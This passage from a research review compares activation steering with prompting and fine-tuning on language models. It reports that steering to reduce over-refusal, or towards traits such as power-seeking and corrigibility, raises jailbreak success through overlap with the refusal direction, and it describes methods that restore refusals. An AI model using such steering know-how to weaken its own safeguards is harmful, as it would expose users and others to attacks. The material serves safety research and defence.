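Auto Steer causes large accuracy losses of 18 and 12 points compared with the models without steering or the prompt. The abstract reports larger drops, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, because it compares Auto Steer with the prompt. Some of the loss comes from answers that were counted as wrong because they lacked a properly marked final choice, but most of those answers were incoherent anyway.

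The prompt preserved accuracy partly because it changed the model's behaviour so little. In the larger model, it raised the behaviour score by 0.02, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. This compares a weak intervention with a strong one, and a more forceful prompt might have changed behaviour more but also reduced accuracy more. In the smaller model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer improved all three scores, so there is no reason to use Auto Steer alone there.

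The drop in accuracy also depended heavily on the behaviour. Accuracy stayed above 60% when the smaller model was steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would give, when it was steered to be educational. Exam answers are already fairly formal and analytical, so steering towards those styles changes the answers little.

Sprejer and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to similar methods, but they tested only one tool on one benchmark and one model family. That is limited evidence, especially as they used the feature values that Auto Steer picked and didn't try weaker ones. Weaker values might have done less damage, since in Phi-3 Mini a clamp of 4 caused a small loss, while a clamp of 12 ruined the model.

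### Choosing features and strengths more carefully

Three months later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that earlier tests had been unfair to sparse autoencoders. They used AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that asks a model to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A judge scores concept, relevance to the request and fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

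overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

AxBench scores each output on concept, instruction following and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often. In the original AxBench results, SAE features did much worse than prompting or fine-tuning.

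Jørgensen and Hansen changed how features were labelled, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. A feature received the label "baseball", for example, if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in the rest. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all. With these changes, for several of the forums, features in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) scored about the same as AxBench had reported for LoRA fine-tuning.

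The claim in the paper's full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is stronger than the results support, since prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is also inexact, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new labels were simpler. Prompting also scored better with the new labels, so LoRA might have improved as well.

The two papers are compatible because AxBench doesn't test knowledge or reasoning. Steering with a feature could add baseball to a fluent reply and still cause a wrong answer on an exam. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled way to damage a model and consider it more useful for research than for products. But their result suggests that a poor choice of feature or strength causes some of the damage in other tests.

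### Twenty-three methods on the same concepts

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the widest comparison so far, with 23 methods and 500 concepts, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The methods include two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning.

A steering strength of 2 means different things in different methods, so they gave each adjustable method its own range of up to 14 settings instead of matching strengths. Where they needed a single setting, they used the one with the best AxBench score. They chose it on the same prompts they used for scoring. This slightly favours methods with many settings over prompting, which has only one.

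The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model at those settings, for 50 concepts. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Rise in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
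| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and producing a concept, reduced relevance the most, by almost half the scale. Steering with the SAE feature reduced relevance more than it increased concept expression, and with the difference in means the loss was nearly as large as the gain. Methods that learn their edit through training generally had better trade-offs than these two, probably because training penalises bad answers directly.

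A-PSR did best among the activation methods. It learns a vector for every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token, and it is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt. In the smaller Gemma, though, it lost 0.48 in relevance.

The task itself causes some loss of relevance. The fixed prompt instructs the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense, and the model went off topic while still writing fluent English. A vector for honesty or refusal wouldn't have to make answers less relevant, so the table is better evidence of the methods' quality than of what is lost by steering for safety.

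The tailored prompt's lead in overall balance depends on weighting all side effects equally, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. The prompt remained undominated in over 99.8% of them for both models. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

The tailored prompt is undominated, but it isn't the best choice for everyone. A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly, with an average side effect of 12% of each measure's range, and a developer who needs that much strength can't get it by strengthening the prompt.

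The ranking of methods by false refusals had little relation to most of the other rankings and was sometimes opposite to them, so a good score for knowledge or fluency is poor evidence that a method avoids over-refusal. Side effects also tended to be larger outside English. When the smaller Gemma model was steered with the difference in means, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the intended effect stayed at 0.31.

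### Adding a concept and removing one

Most of the tests comparing steering with prompting so far add something to the text, but safety often requires removing something. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, June 2026) tested both, with 60 concepts to add and toxicity to remove. It compared prompting and LoRA with three steering methods on SmolLM3 and three sizes of Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters.

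Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding concepts, but worse at removing toxicity from replies to prompts written to provoke it. Prompting's advantage in the other comparisons may therefore not extend to suppressing unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning ran for only 30 steps, and more training might have changed its ranking.

When steering succeeded in adding a concept, fluency and instruction following fell sharply, at least partly because the output became repetitive. Macocco and colleagues also tested two versions of every model, one with only its initial training and one further trained to follow instructions. Steering was far less effective on the instruction-trained versions. Developers nearly always deploy models of this kind, so results from models with only initial training probably overstate what steering can do in practice.

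They also show that the perplexity of generated text is an unreliable measure of its quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can score well. The share of distinct words in a text matched the judge's fluency scores more closely. For example, "I am here for you. I am here for you." has five distinct words out of ten, a ratio of 0.5. Perplexity on a fixed text, such as the Wikipedia articles in the DSAS tests, avoids this problem, since the steered model can't make that text repetitive.

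The researchers also checked the judge against their own ratings of 1,200 outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. The judge was too lenient on instruction following. For example, when a model was told to explain a belief, it sometimes defined the word "belief" instead, and the judge gave these answers full marks while people gave them half. Claims that steering preserves instruction following deserve more doubt when they rest on this kind of judge.

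### Less over-refusal, weaker resistance to attacks

The refusal vectors in the earlier cases made models safer and less useful. A developer can also steer the other way, to stop a cautious model from refusing harmless requests, and then safety is the thing at risk. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether such an edit changes only what the developer meant to change. They call this specificity and split it into three parts:

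- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives, which here is the refusal of plainly harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives under harder conditions, such as jailbreaks.

The study tested five methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, to make the vector less likely to weaken refusals. The table shows the scores before and after steering with a difference in means. The last two columns give a separate safety model's ratings of how safe the responses were.

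| Model | Harmless lookalikes answered | MMLU | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 84% to 92% | 55% to 48% | 97% to 93% | 55% to 27% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 84% to 94% | 62% to 59% | 88% to 86% | 60% to 44% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% to 100% | 49% to 50% | 95% to 87% | 92% to 77% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 63% to 81% | 29% to 29% | 92% to 96% | 60% to 44% |

Over-refusal fell in all four models, and refusals of plain harmful requests mostly held steady. Resistance to jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points across all 20 combinations of method and model. It fell by 9 to 25 points even with a method that removes the component that the over-refusal direction shares with a direction for justified refusals.

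Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserved general abilities, because only one method on one model caused a statistically significant loss. Their results support this conclusion for large losses, but 500 questions per benchmark are too few to rule out smaller ones, and the 7-point fall on MMLU in Llama 3.1 could well be real.

To explain the pattern, they plotted activations from one layer of Qwen2.5. Harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests would also steer it towards answering jailbroken ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of one layer.

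There may also be a simpler reason. In the earlier logit example, refusal's lead over answering determines how likely the model is to refuse. Suppose steering cuts that lead by 2 logits on every prompt. The leads below are invented.

| Prompt | Lead before | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 99.8% | 98% |
| Jailbreak | 0.5 | 62% | 18% |
| Harmless lookalike | 0 | 50% | 12% |

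Steering pushes the model away from refusal by the same amount in every row. The refusal rate for plain harmful requests hardly changes because the model starts well above the threshold for refusing them, whereas a jailbreak has already brought it close to that threshold. If this explanation is right, a developer who tests only plain requests will always see a safer model than an attacker using jailbreaks does.

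A gate that steers the model only on prompts that look harmless might not help, because it would also steer the model on harmful prompts disguised as harmless ones.

The problem also occurs with vectors that aren't about refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory. This worked, but it made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant text. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors made for truthfulness, reasoning, structured output and fewer needless refusals all weakened safety. Attack success rose to more than 80% on standard benchmarks.

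### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu and colleagues, whose tests of a CAST gate came up earlier, looked for side effects over a wider range of behaviour. They used 17 datasets in seven groups, including bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging a conversation. They steered three models on one group at a time and measured the rest. Their summary figure, entanglement, is the typical size of the unintended changes:

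entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 7.1, because squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. Accidental improvements therefore count as side effects too, so high entanglement doesn't always mean harm.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed the most. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, so a developer who tested only reasoning would think the edit had few side effects. Both reasoning tests were multiple choice, however, and may understate the loss, since Raj found larger losses when models had to write out their working.

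Some side effects had no obvious link to the target. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma 2's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1's to the right. When the researchers steered models to comply with harmful requests, flattery increased, but Qwen2.5 showed almost no change in explicit bias or everyday morality. We can't tell from these experiments how steering towards refusal would affect the same behaviours, because they steered towards harmful compliance.

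Siu and colleagues normally screened candidate vectors by how much they changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, a check that takes little compute. When they skipped it, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built contrastive activation addition vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They propose that such vectors affect jailbreaks because they happen to point partly along or against the model's refusal direction.

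On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points. With simple jailbreak wording, it often raised attack success by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. The judge had a separate category for incomprehensible answers, so they didn't have to be counted as refusals or successful attacks.

They then compared each vector's alignment with the refusal direction to its effect on attack success. In five models, alignment accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in this effect. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors pointing against refusal and less often with vectors pointing along it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relationship. The published statistics imply that they tested only about nine vectors per model, but a pattern this strong in five models is unlikely to be chance.

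The same overlap predicts over-refusal. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector points away from the refusal direction, and steering with it reduced needless refusals. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights points along the refusal direction, and steering with it sharply increased them.

If overlap is the cause, removing it should remove the effect. Li and colleagues subtracted the overlapping part from each vector:

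v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If r̂ = (1, 0), a vector of (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3). In the five larger models, this reduced the average shift in attack success by only 15% to 25%.

That reduction is surprisingly small given how well r̂ predicts the effect. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may involve several directions, of which r̂ is only one, and later layers may recreate the part that the subtraction removed. If there are several refusal directions, a vector that opposes one would tend to oppose the others too, so r̂ could predict the effect well even though subtracting its component does little to reduce it.

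### Removing a learned direction instead

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (August 2026) kept the subtraction but used training to choose the direction. They call the method CAST, for constrained ablation for safe steering. It is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering, which has the same acronym.

Training looks for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful prompts, under two constraints:

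1. On prompts that call for the steered trait, the model's predictions must stay close to those under the original vector.
2. On harmless prompts, words typical of refusals must not become more likely than in the unsteered model.

Each constraint has a weight that grows while the model violates it and shrinks once the model satisfies it. The developer therefore doesn't have to balance the three aims by hand, and sets only how much change in the steering effect to tolerate.

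They tested the method with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows attack success for seven kinds of prompt, including three attacks absent from training. Each cell gives the average over all traits and attacks, followed by the worst case.

| Setting | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
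| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The learned direction does far better than the standard refusal direction, and most of the steering effect remains. The repaired vectors had 105% of the original vectors' effect on the target behaviour in the smaller Qwen, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen. Needless refusals didn't noticeably increase on ordinary instructions. On XSTest, they rose by up to 4 points in Llama compared with the original vectors, but the largest rise only returned the rate towards its unsteered level.

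Both constraints were necessary. The next table shows changes relative to the unsteered model when Li and Kasneci steered Llama 3.1 towards corrigibility, which was graded from 0 to 10.

| Version | Attack success | Needless refusals | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 points | −1.8 points | +1.68 |
| Full method | +1.6 | −1.8 | +1.75 |
| No limit on refusals | +0.2 | +13.2 | +1.50 |
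| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | +9.8 | −1.34 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | +50.4 | −4.15 |

The earlier trade-off returns when the model is trained without the limits: it is about 2 points safer than with the full method but refuses half of the harmless requests.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. The results support this for three traits, which the researchers picked because they respond well to steering. If the method only removed a harmful part, attack success should return to its unsteered level, but in the smaller Qwen it often fell well below that. Against one automated attack, it fell by 19 points when the repaired vectors were added and by 32 when they were subtracted. If the vectors pushed along a single safety direction, one sign should lower attack success and the other should raise it. The training objective rewards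 extra refusals, which may explain part of the fall, but some of it may come from edits that disrupt the attack regardless of their direction.
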